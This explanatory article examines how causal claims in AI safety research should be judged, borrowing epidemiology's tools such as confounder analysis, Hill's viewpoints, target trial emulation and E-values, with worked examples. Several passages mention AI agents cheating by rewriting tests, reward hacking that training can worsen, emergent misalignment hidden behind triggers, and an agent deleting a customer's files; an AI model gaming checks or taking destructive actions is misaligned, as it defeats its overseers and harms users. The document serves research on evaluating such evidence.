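# Can AI research assistants be trusted to draw causal conclusions in safety research?

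## What a causal claim in AI safety research asserts

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how people can prevent this. Many of its findings are causal, such as that a training method made a model less deceptive, that a group of neurons produces a model's refusals, or that a faulty tool led an automated system to delete a customer's files. Developers act on these findings by, for example, keeping the training method or replacing the tool. If the finding was wrong, they believe they have fixed a problem that is still there.

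AI research assistants now do some of this work. They are language models, usually with tools and the ability to run code, that do part or all of a research task. Researchers call them agents when they choose their own steps. These assistants can analyse a data set, run an experiment and write up a causal conclusion in confident prose. Whether anyone should rely on that conclusion depends on what it asserts and what would have to be true for the data to support it.

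Most of the vocabulary for judging causal claims comes from statistics and from epidemiology, the study of the causes and spread of disease in populations. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard epidemiology textbook, define a causal effect before they introduce any method for estimating one. The online notes *Introduction to causal inference* quote their complaint about a literature "plagued by studies in which the causal question is not explicitly stated". Machine learning research has the same problem. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, found that most studies comparing already published models treat the associations in their data as causal effects.

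### Seeing and setting

Suppose a company's software sends each user's question to either a large or a small language model and logs how good the answers were. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that if the software sends the harder questions to the large model, that model may look worse in the log even if it would have beaten the small one on every question. The log shows an association, meaning that two quantities vary together, whatever the reason. The company wants to know the causal effect, which is the difference in an outcome between setting a factor to one value and setting it to another.

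The standard notation distinguishes these. P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome Y among the cases where X occurred. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X from outside in every case, which is called an intervention. In the company's log, P(good answer | large model) is the probability of a good answer among the questions that reached the large model, which were mostly hard, whereas P(good answer | do(large model)) is the probability if every question had gone to the large model.

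A second notation expresses the same idea case by case. Each question has two potential outcomes, the score it would get from the large model and the score it would get from the small one, and the causal effect for that question is the difference between them. The log holds only one score per question, so researchers usually estimate the average effect over many questions instead. This average can differ greatly from the raw difference between groups. In a worked example from UC Davis' *A Definition of Causal Effect*, the risk of the outcome would be 50% whether everyone or nobody got the treatment, so the average effect is zero. Yet the risk is 54% among people who actually got the treatment and 43% among those who didn't, a difference of 11 percentage points.

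### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram of factors joined by arrows from causes to their direct effects. In the company's case, one arrow runs from the question's difficulty to the choice of model, another from difficulty to answer quality, and a third from the choice of model to answer quality. Intervening on the choice of model removes the arrow from difficulty to that choice, so any remaining association between model and quality must come from the model.

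Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Confounders can create an association or hide one. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example from the study of AI models. Newer models have newer architectures and reach a given benchmark score with much less computing power. Over the same years, however, developers have tuned their training data more and more closely to the benchmarks, so the improvement may not be due to the architecture. The usual remedy is to adjust for the confounder by comparing cases that share the same value of it, then averaging the comparisons.

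A mediator is a factor through which a cause acts on the outcome. If an instruction to be careful leads a coding agent to run more tests, and the tests expose a dangerous bug, then testing mediates the instruction's effect on the program's safety. A researcher who compared only runs with equal amounts of testing would miss this effect.

A collider, the least intuitive of the three, is a common effect of two factors, and selecting or adjusting on it creates an association between them. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of two independent coin tosses. Once you learn that at least one landed tails, each toss tells you something about the other. In AI research, the decision to publish is a collider. König and colleagues describe labs that privately test many variants of a model on a benchmark and publish the best score. Both the lab and the score influence what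 gets published, so among published models, those labs' training choices look better than they are. A careless check can mistake a collider for a confounder because both are associated with the cause and the outcome. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* makes this point using kidney disease as a common effect of smoking and preeclampsia (a dangerous condition of pregnancy).

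### What to measure, and whether the data can settle it

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. The question "Is model A better?" does not specify one. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) distinguishes two estimands that are easily confused. The first is the average outcome if the whole population of users had model A, written E[Y(do(A = a))]. The second is the average outcome for users in one particular context. The two can disagree about which model is better.

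Researchers also change the estimand without noticing when they replace it with one that is cheaper to measure, so even a flawless experiment may not answer their original question. For example, many studies that aim to measure how much private data a model leaks after seeing it once in its main training instead fine-tune a finished model on that data several times. König and colleagues argue that this overstates the leak, because repetition makes models memorise.

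Identification is the argument that the data and stated assumptions determine the causal effect. It is separate from precision. Frauen and colleagues imagine a study that scores answers with an AI judge biased towards long ones, with no human ratings to check it against. Scoring a million more answers would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. An unmeasured confounder also prevents identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that the observed frequencies are then compatible with any value for the effect of the intervention.

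When researchers have measured the confounders, they can often use what Pearl called the back-door criterion. It requires a set of factors Z that contains no effect of X and that blocks every path between X and Y beginning with an arrow into X. Given such a set,

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

The formula averages the outcome rates across the levels of Z, weighting each level by its share of all cases, whether or not they got X.

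Randomisation makes most of this unnecessary. If a coin toss decides which model answers a question, neither the question's difficulty nor anything about the user can influence the choice, even if nobody recorded it. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of readers who like concise prose, choose a model known for it and then rate it highly. The logs don't include that taste, but a coin toss stops it from affecting which model they get. Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. Randomising the model does not correct for a biased judge.

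### Four kinds of causal claim

Causal claims in safety research come in at least four kinds, and evidence that would establish one can be nearly worthless for another.

Some causal claims concern training. "This training method reduced deception" compares two versions of a training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls, from architecture and data to the random seeds. König and colleagues define the effect as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for one particular recipe. They use expected outcomes because two runs of the same method can produce different results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models with a known fault and trained them towards giving answers that agree with one another. One version of this training cut reward hacking, which is gaming a score instead of doing the task, by an average of 27.7 percentage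 points. However, the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in roughly a fifth of the runs, so a researcher who trained only once could honestly have reported either a decrease or an increase. Testing a training claim therefore requires running the same recipe several times with the change and several times without it, and the recipe needs to resemble the one the developer will use.

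"This mitigation works" is a claim about a safeguard added to a system. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), for example, either one agent or a team of nine built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs down, but could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's; with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Adding a written safety specification and putting one agent in charge of safety brought the teams back into the single agent's range. On a second task, a news recommender, the same combination only partly closed the gap for Claude Opus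 4.6.

The claim that the combination improved safety on the sepsis task is well supported, because the experimenters set how each team was organised and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. Their explanation of why it did is a separate, weaker causal claim. For each run, they recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. The single agent's advantage over the team, 24.1 points across the five Claude models, fell to 3.9 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, a reduction of 84%. But the experimenters did not set the behaviours, so something else could explain both the behaviours and the scores. For example, a run whose code happened to be clean might be both easier to test and more accurate, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the effect of the clean code to testing. The annotator,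 Claude Sonnet 4.6, also received each run's final score before marking the behaviours, though it was instructed to mark a behaviour only if it could quote evidence.

A claim that a mitigation works also needs tests outside the conditions in which developers built the mitigation. Narrow training on something like insecure code can make a model misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this misbehavior behind triggers in the context. A model tested without the trigger would then appear to be fixed when it was not.

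Causal claims about a model's internals take the form "this component produces refusals". Finding that a component is active whenever the model refuses shows only an association, since the component might detect harmful requests without helping to cause the refusal. Researchers can get better evidence by switching the component off to see whether refusals stop, switching it on for harmless requests to see whether refusals begin, and doing the same to other components for comparison. Even this evidence supports only a limited claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that researchers have found localised components associated with refusal in particular model families and under particular attacks, but that this does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top. Researchers often support a causal claim with a score for how faithfully the proposed mechanism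 reproduces the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects that "validation is not identification" and calls for researchers to state their assumptions and test at least one of them.

"This fault caused the incident" differs from the rest because it concerns a single past event. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files after one of its tools returned an incomplete list of the files in use. An experiment with a thousand fresh runs might show that incomplete lists make deletions more likely, which would establish that the fault can cause such an incident. Whether it caused this one depends on what the agent would have done in the same run with a complete list, since it might have deleted the files anyway. Testing the claim requires a record of the steps from the fault to the deletion and, if possible, a replay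 from the moment before the fault with only the fault corrected.

### An invented example: the safety reminder

In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent on 2,000 tasks. For half of them, the agent's instructions include a reminder not to cheat, for instance by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass. Staff later count the tasks on which it cheated.

| | With reminder | Without reminder |
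|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Hard tasks | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All tasks | 272 of 1,000 (27.2%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |

Overall, the agent cheated more than three times as often with the reminder, but it cheated less often with the reminder on both easy and hard tasks. The overall rates differ in the opposite direction because hard tasks made up nine tenths of the tasks behind the 27.2% average with the reminder, but only one tenth of those behind the 7.6% average without it. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites early Covid-19 figures in which Italy had a higher death rate among known cases than China overall, but a lower one in every age group.

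Suppose engineers looked at each task first and switched the reminder on when the task seemed hard. Difficulty is then a confounder, so adjusting for it is right. Half of the 2,000 tasks are easy and half are hard, so the back-door formula weights them equally. The cheating rate is (2% + 30%) / 2 = 16% with the reminder and (4% + 40%) / 2 = 22% without it, so the reminder lowers cheating by 6 percentage points. The reduction depends on the mix of tasks; for a company whose tasks are 90% easy, the same rates give 4.8% with the reminder and 7.6% without it, a reduction of 2.8 points. These estimates are correct only if difficulty was the only confounder, which would be false if, for example, the engineers had also favoured the reminder for an older and less reliable version of the agent.

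The same numbers in the table could come from a different experiment, in which a coin toss decides whether the agent sees the reminder, and the agent then picks a task from a shared queue. The reminder includes a line about not leaving difficult work to others, so the agent picks a hard task nine times in ten with it and one time in ten without it. Difficulty is now a mediator. The reminder does raise cheating, from 7.6% to 27.2%, because it steers the agent towards tasks on which it cheats a lot. Adjusting for difficulty would hide this harm and make the reminder look beneficial. The 6-point reduction could still describe the reminder's effect on an agent whose task somebody else has fixed, provided that nothing else influences both the choice of task and the cheating.

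Pearl shows that the order of events is not enough to decide what to adjust for, because adjusting for something that came before the reminder can introduce bias. Suppose teams label some tasks "hard" in advance. Cautious teams apply the label freely and also tend to use the reminder. Tasks with poor automatic tests tend to get the label too, and poor tests make cheating easy. If those are the only links, the label affects neither the reminder nor the cheating. It is a collider, a shared effect of team caution and poor tests, and adjusting for it creates a false association between the reminder and cheating. The unadjusted comparison of 27.2% with 7.6% is then the correct one.

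All three stories can produce the same table. Pearl proves that causal graphs of these shapes can each generate any data that the others can, so more runs or a better statistical test will not distinguish them. The epidemiological commentary *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* warns that those who believe in "letting the data speak for themselves" will be disappointed. An AI research assistant that receives only the table is in no better position than a person. It has to either find out who or what decided when the reminder appeared and what "hard" meant, or fix the set of tasks first and then randomise the reminder. If both groups have the same mix of easy and hard tasks, this kind of reversal cannot occur.

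### What researchers can rerun

Safety research has a large advantage over epidemiology in running experiments. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, but a researcher with access to a model can start two copies from the same state, show the reminder to only one, and give both the same task. One pair proves little because a model's output varies from run to run, but running more pairs often takes only computing time. An assistant that can launch runs itself can therefore often replace a doubtful adjustment with an experiment.

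The advantage is smaller for training. Small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly, but König and colleagues observe that developers can train only once at the largest scale. Ideally, researchers would compare many runs with the change to many without it. With only one run, they have to reason from smaller models, other people's published models or variation within that run.

Records of deployed systems are closer to the data epidemiologists work with, because past users or a company's software chose the models, not at random. New randomised trials on users are possible, but Jin and Syrgkanis note that they are disruptive and therefore stay small. Replaying other models on saved questions recovers the answers those models would have given, but not how users would have judged them. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replays combined with even a small randomised trial can identify how good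 each model is, under assumptions that include a saved record of everything that shaped the model's answer. The proof does not need the large log of past use, which only makes the estimate more precise.

Their proof covers single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user reacts to each answer, and no log contains reactions to answers the user never saw. Incidents involving agents usually span many steps and involve files and services that have since changed. The provider may also have withdrawn that version of the model by the time an investigation starts, so a rerun would test a different system from the one that failed.

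## Setting the standard of evidence: what epidemiology requires

When researchers cannot rerun a system, they must judge a causal claim from records of what happened. Epidemiologists usually work this way, because they cannot randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. Since the 1960s they have worked out what to check about an association before treating it as evidence of a cause. The same checks apply when an AI research assistant draws a causal conclusion from logs.

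### Hill's nine viewpoints

The best-known guide is *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave in January 1965. Hill left the philosophy of causation aside and asked whether changing the suspected cause would make the illness more or less frequent. He proposed nine things to consider before answering. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, compared the nine with causal graphs and two other modern approaches, and concluded that some still matter much more than others.

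Hill put the strength of the association first. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at twenty to thirty times the rate. Any other explanation would require a feature of life so closely tied to smoking that it should be easy to detect. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, and Hill found it much easier to imagine another explanation there, such as diet or lack of exercise. Shimonovich and colleagues accept this reasoning only alongside an assessment of possible confounders, since confounding can also produce large associations, as it did in the invented example of the safety reminder.

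A biological gradient, or dose-response curve, means that more of the cause goes with more of the effect. Among British doctors, yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 rose from 0.07 in non-smokers to 0.57, 1.39 and 2.27 in progressively heavier smokers. Hill thought this gradient greatly strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer. Shimonovich and colleagues think a gradient adds less than people assume, because a confounder that rises with the dose produces the same curve. For example, if engineers add more warnings to tasks that look harder, cheating may rise with the number of warnings even though each warning reduces it.

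Hill used "consistency" to mean that different people had observed the association in different places and by different methods. For example, thirty-six studies of two different designs had linked smoking to lung cancer. Hill gave little weight to exact repetition. In one of his examples, researchers compare recent domestic crises among patients awaiting surgery for a burst ulcer and among hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia operation but not treatment for a burst ulcer, so the comparison exaggerates the link between crises and ulcers however often researchers repeat it. Running an AI assistant's analysis a hundred times on the same log has the same weakness. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses, which researchers call triangulation, is stronger evidence.

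Specificity means that the suspected cause is associated with one outcome and not with others. Among about a thousand nickel refinery workers and pensioners in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer over ten years when Hill would have expected one, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses when he would have expected a fraction of one. Deaths from causes other than cancer were close to the national rate. Hill was willing to conclude from this single group that the refinery was dangerous. But he warned against demanding specificity, since milk can carry scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases. Shimonovich and colleagues find specificity too rare to be much use and recommend negative controls instead.

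Temporality requires that the cause come before the effect, and Shimonovich and colleagues leave this requirement unchanged. It is easy to overlook in records. If a company adds a safety reminder to projects where the agent has already cheated, a log that shows which projects have the reminder but not when it was added will show a correlation between the reminder and cheating, because the cheating led to the reminder.

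Three of the viewpoints concern how well a causal explanation fits what people already know. Plausibility asks for a believable mechanism, coherence asks that the explanation not seriously conflict with established facts, and analogy asks for a similar case that researchers already understand. Hill did not insist on plausibility because it depends on the knowledge of the day. For example, a nineteenth-century essayist thought it absurd to infer that a ship's passenger might catch typhus from vermin, but vermin do spread typhus. Shimonovich and colleagues found little clear use for coherence or analogy, and recommended drawing the supposed mechanism as a causal graph so that others can challenge each arrow. Such scrutiny matters more when the analyst is a language model, because it can explain a false association as fluently as a true one.

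The remaining viewpoint is experiment, which means checking whether the disease becomes rarer when people stop smoking or a factory reduces its dust. Hill thought this could provide the strongest support for a causal claim, and Shimonovich and colleagues agree.

Hill wanted to know whether some other explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect did. He did not intend his nine viewpoints as a test with a pass mark. He rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" and said that none of the nine could settle whether a link was causal and none was indispensable. He made no exception for temporality, although *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a recent review that applies the viewpoints, attributes one to him. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for presenting the list as a checklist, without any method for deciding when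 to tick an item or how to add up the ticks. An AI assistant makes the same mistake if it goes through all nine and reports that a claim meets seven.

Hill also objected to relying on significance tests. He held that they show what chance could have produced but contribute nothing more to proving a causal hypothesis. An assistant with a log of a million runs can find almost any difference statistically significant, including one that comes entirely from confounding.

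Finally, he thought that the evidence needed for action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but making people give up cigarettes would take very strong evidence. By the same reasoning, a company needs better evidence to remove a safeguard than to add a cheap and harmless one.

### Hormone therapy and the trial that researchers would have run

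Hill's viewpoints help a reader judge an association that someone has already found. They offer little guidance on designing the analysis, and poor design misled epidemiologists about hormone therapy after menopause.

Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues followed 59,337 women in the Nurses' Health Study for up to 16 years (*Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*). In a later report on the study (*Hormone replacement therapy & cardiovascular disease*, 1997), they found that women who took combined hormones had 0.39 times the risk of major coronary heart disease of women who took none, after adjusting for other risk factors. Other cohort studies, which also followed groups of women over time, found a lower risk too. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled them and found a relative risk of 0.66 for combined therapy. US prescriptions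 for hormone therapy more than doubled in the ten years to 1992, reaching 31.7 million.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either a daily hormone tablet or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio of 1.24, meaning that coronary heart disease occurred in the hormone group at 1.24 times the rate in the placebo group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.97 to 1.60 after a correction for repeated checks during the trial. The trial therefore left some doubt about whether the tablets caused harm, but almost no doubt that the cohort studies were wrong to find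 a large protective effect. In the first year, the hazard ratio was 1.81. The tablets did lower LDL cholesterol, so a trial that measured only this surrogate outcome would have suggested a benefit.

Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such errors when a real trial is impossible. Researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would like to run (the target trial), then imitate each part of it with existing records.

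Researchers emulating a trial first decide who would have been eligible, using facts known at the time of entry. For this trial, the Women's Health Initiative admitted postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79 who had a uterus. An emulation applies the same rules to each woman's records. Researchers then define the treatment strategies precisely enough to follow, such as starting a particular daily tablet or not starting one. "Hormone use" is too vague because it combines women who started last week with women who started ten years ago.

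Records cannot reproduce random assignment, so researchers adjust for the confounders they have measured and assume that they have missed nothing important.

The hormone cohort studies seem to have gone wrong by starting follow-up too late. In a trial, a woman becomes eligible, is assigned a treatment and begins follow-up at the same moment. The cohort studies instead began following women who were already taking hormones. *Point*, an epidemiological commentary, explains that most of these women had already come through the early period of raised risk when follow-up began. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones were largely missing from the comparison.

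The protocol also defines the outcome and how researchers will detect it, using the same method in both groups. It then states the estimand, which in medicine is usually the intention-to-treat effect or the per-protocol effect. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Swedish emulation, estimated both. Its intention-to-treat analysis compared women who started therapy with women who did not, whatever they did later. Its per-protocol analysis stopped counting a woman once she departed from her original strategy. The choice of estimand can change the result a great deal. In the Women's Health Initiative, about four in ten women stopped taking their tablets, and the hazard ratio rose from 1.24 to 1.50 when Manson and colleagues stopped counting women six months after they departed from their assigned treatment. The last part of the protocol is the analysis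 plan. Researchers should settle it, including every adjustment, before they see how the outcomes differ between the groups.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues applied this method to the Nurses' Health Study in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). They treated the records as a series of small trials, each comparing eligible women who had just started combined therapy with eligible women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole period, so the large benefit had disappeared. The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining gap between their results and the trial's.

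All four confidence intervals included 1, the value for no effect, so the re-analysis could not have established harm on its own. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's result before they began. Still, they used the same cohort that had suggested a large benefit, so the different result did not come from better data.

The same mistake can occur when analyzing logs of AI agents. In an invented example, a company's software shows a reminder not to cheat to a random half of the runs still going at step 50. Out of 1,000 runs, the agent cheats in 100 before step 50, and the software stops those runs. Of the remaining 900, the agent goes on to cheat in 10% of runs both with and without the reminder, so the reminder has no effect. An assistant that compares all runs with and without the reminder will find cheating in 45 of 450 (10%) with it and in 145 of 550 (26%) without it. The rates differ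 because a run had to last 50 steps without cheating to get the reminder, so the 100 stopped runs all count as runs without it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and starting the count at step 50 in both groups removes it.

Design errors of this kind are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a representative sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, in which 70% had at least one bias that the investigators' design had introduced. In 2025, an international group published the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist for reporting emulations, to make such errors easier to spot. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, authors have to specify each part of the target trial and how they imitated it with their data. They should also state the assumptions behind a causal reading,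 how they tested them, and the study's limitations. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that the journal *PLOS Medicine* would ask for this reporting in new submissions.

A complete report can still describe a bad study. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using TARGET, a 21-item reporting checklist, to score a study's quality or risk of bias. This matters for AI assistants because they can easily fill in every item. Completing the checklist still helps readers, because it puts a wrong start date or a vague treatment in writing, where they can find it.

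### Looking for confounders that nobody measured

Emulation fixes the design, but it still assumes that researchers have measured every important confounder. Negative controls can partly test this assumption. A negative control is a comparison in which no effect is possible, so any apparent effect reveals bias. Shimonovich and colleagues imagine a study of whether alcohol makes people more likely to develop active tuberculosis. In their example, overcrowded housing is a confounder because it leads to both drinking and tuberculosis. It also spreads head lice, which alcohol does not cause. If drinkers still have more head lice after the researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the result for tuberculosis is suspect too.

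Good negative controls can be much easier to find in AI research than in medicine, where most things that share a confounder with the outcome also affect the outcome. In one version of the safety-reminder example, engineers switched the reminder on for tasks that looked hard. A researcher could run the agent without the reminder on all 2,000 tasks, then compare the tasks that originally had the reminder with those that didn't. The reminder cannot affect runs in which it never appears, so any difference between the two groups must come from the tasks or from chance. At the cheating rates in the original table, the agent would cheat on 36.4% of the tasks that originally had the reminder and 7.6% of the others, which would show the researcher that the original comparison was biased.

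The same rerun also comes close to answering the original question. On the same tasks, the agent cheated 27.2% of the time with the reminder and 36.4% without it. If the agent and its other instructions were the same in both sets of runs, the researcher can conclude, without measuring difficulty, that the reminder reduced cheating on those tasks by about 9 percentage points.

When no rerun is possible, researchers can ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. This is Hill's argument about strength in numerical form. Let a be the risk ratio that links the confounder to the treatment, and b the risk ratio that links it to the outcome. The largest risk ratio that confounding alone can then produce is

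a × b / (a + b − 1).

Suppose the two links are equally strong. Setting a and b both to E, making the expression equal to the observed risk ratio RR, and solving for E gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A confounder cannot explain the whole association if its links to the exposure and the outcome are both weaker than the E-value, E. One link can be weaker than E if the other is stronger, but neither can be weaker than the observed risk ratio, RR. If RR is below 1, researchers take its reciprocal before calculating E.

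In the safety-reminder example, the risk ratio is 27.2 / 7.6, or about 3.6, which gives an E-value of about 6.6. Task difficulty is a stronger confounder than that. Hard tasks made up 90% of the tasks with the reminder and 10% of those without it, a ratio of 9. With the reminder, the agent cheated 15 times as often on hard tasks as on easy ones, and without it, 10 times as often. Even with the smaller of these figures, confounding could produce a risk ratio of 9 × 10 / (9 + 10 − 1) = 5, more than enough to explain the observed 3.6. An assistant might report the E-value as reassuring because few confounders in medicine are that strong, but an E-value means little until somebody compares it with the confounders likely in the setting being studied.

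The E-value also covers only confounding. The risk ratio of 0.39 in the Nurses' Health Study has an E-value of about 4.6, which would have made confounding look like an unlikely explanation. If the main problem was that the count began with women who had already been taking hormones for some time, the E-value could not have revealed it. The E-value also doesn't distinguish between the versions of the reminder example. It is still 6.6 when a coin toss decides who sees the reminder, even though there is no confounding in that version.

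### How often emulation matches a trial

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested how well careful analysis of records can reproduce the results of randomised trials. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss reported emulations of 32 drug trials using three US insurance databases. They registered every protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments. They chose trials that looked feasible to emulate, with the main confounders on record, so their results show what the method can do in favourable conditions.

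The team matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and this could change the results substantially. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for serious cardiovascular events was 0.87. The insurance data gave 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after it. Across the whole project, the insurance results agreed better with the trials when the data allowed the team to imitate them more closely.

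| Trials emulated | Correlation between trial and emulation | Emulated estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval | Full or partial agreement on statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| 16 with close emulation | 0.93 | 88% | 94% |
| 16 with looser emulation | 0.53 | 50% | 56% |

Wang and Schneeweiss devised the split between close and looser emulation after the project began, so the contrast is exploratory. They completed two of the emulations before any results from the matching trials were published, and both agreed with the trials on every measure.

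Some emulations failed to match their trials because they asked a different question. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the risk ratio was 0.85, but the emulation gave 1.13, on the opposite side of 1. The trial had required patients to stop their existing maintenance treatment when they joined, which can temporarily worsen symptoms, and the emulation could not reproduce this with insurance data. Its negative control, pneumonia, showed no sign of a problem. Across the project, 83% of 35 control outcomes came out as expected, and five of the six emulations with a failed control still agreed strongly with their trials. Control outcomes are therefore useful evidence about bias, but they cannot settle whether a result is correct. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a follow-up study, examined how much of the disagreement between trials and emulations comes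 from such mismatches.

A broader review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found weaker agreement across 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs with closer emulation. On average, the emulations' estimates were not clearly higher or lower than the trials' estimates, so a single adjustment could not have corrected them all.

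These were specialists working with detailed records, and most knew the trial they were trying to match. There is no reason to expect better agreement from an AI assistant that adjusts a company's log for a few convenient variables.

### Questions for an AI-written causal claim

The table restates these requirements as questions a reader can ask about an assistant's report. The last column shows where a new experiment would be better than any adjustment of the old data. Where a rerun is impossible, the answers have to be enough to support the claim.

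| Requirement | Question to ask | Is a rerun better than adjustment? |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Which runs could have entered the comparison, judging only by facts known before they began? | Yes. Fix the set of tasks first and keep all of them. |
| Treatment strategies | Could somebody else apply both versions from the description, including the exact prompts? | No. A rerun needs the same description. |
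| Assignment | Who or what decided which runs got the treatment, and why? | Yes. Randomising deals with confounders that nobody recorded. |
| Start of follow-up | Does counting begin at the same point in both groups? | Yes. Assign the treatment at the start of each run. |
| Outcome | Did the same method detect the outcome in both groups? | No. A biased judge will be just as biased in new runs. |
| Estimand | Is this the effect of giving an instruction or of the agent following it, and on which mix of tasks? | Only after somebody has chosen the estimand. |
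| Analysis | Did the assistant fix its plan before it saw the outcomes? | Yes. New data can test a plan that the old data suggested. |
| Temporality | Could early signs of the outcome have led to the treatment? | Yes. Set the treatment before the outcome can occur. |
| Strength and E-value | How strong would a confounder have to be, and is any likely one that strong? | Yes. Randomising removes the need to guess. |
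| Gradient | Could a confounder rise along with the dose? | Yes. Assign the doses at random. |
| Negative control | Does the same analysis find an effect where none is possible? | Yes. Run both groups' tasks without the treatment. |
| Consistency | Has a method with different weaknesses given the same answer? | Only if the rerun changes the method. |
| Plausibility | Which arrows in the causal graph does the explanation need, and has anyone tested them? | Yes. Intervene on the supposed mechanism. |

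## Drawing a causal conclusion from existing data

An AI research assistant often receives a log or a finished data set and cannot run new experiments. To reach a causal conclusion, it has to decide whether the data can answer the question, choose a research design and what to adjust for, estimate the effect, and check the result. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well models do this. Most published scores are for models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, and some of those older models are several generations old.

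### An early test with letters instead of facts

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Corr2Cause benchmark. To test causal reasoning separately from knowledge of the world, they used only letters to name the variables. They generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in all, and worked out which correlations each would produce. Graphs that produce the same pattern of correlations cannot be told apart from data alone, so they sorted the graphs by pattern into 2,376 groups. Each question describes one pattern and proposes a causal relation, which follows only if it holds in every graph that produces that pattern.

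In one question, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, A is independent of B, and there are no other variables. Does A directly affect C? An arrow must join A and C, another must join B and C, and none can join A and B. A and B would be correlated if the arrows formed a chain (A → C → B or B → C → A) or if C caused both. Only A → C ← B, with C as a collider, leaves A and B independent, so the answer is yes. In another question, the only variables are A and B, which correlate. It does not follow that A affects B, because B might affect A.

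The answer to the three-letter question depends on the assumption that nothing else is involved. If something unmeasured could cause both A and C, the same three facts would no longer show that A affects C. An analyst working from real logs can almost never be sure that no such cause exists.

Jin and colleagues tested seventeen models and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model finds most of the valid relations and accepts few invalid ones. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 29.1, while tossing a coin scored 20.4. The best score, 33.4, came from BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 accepted every valid claim that two variables had a common cause, or confounder, but about 88% of the common-cause claims it accepted did not follow from the correlations.

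Models trained on Corr2Cause questions apparently learned to rely on wording. In the training questions, phrases such as "a cause for" tended to appear with invalid relations. The best model scored 94.7 on the original test questions, but only 67.9 after Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet in them, so that A became Z and B became Y. GPT2-Large fell from 94.3 to 32.0. Rewording the proposed relations also lowered every model's score.

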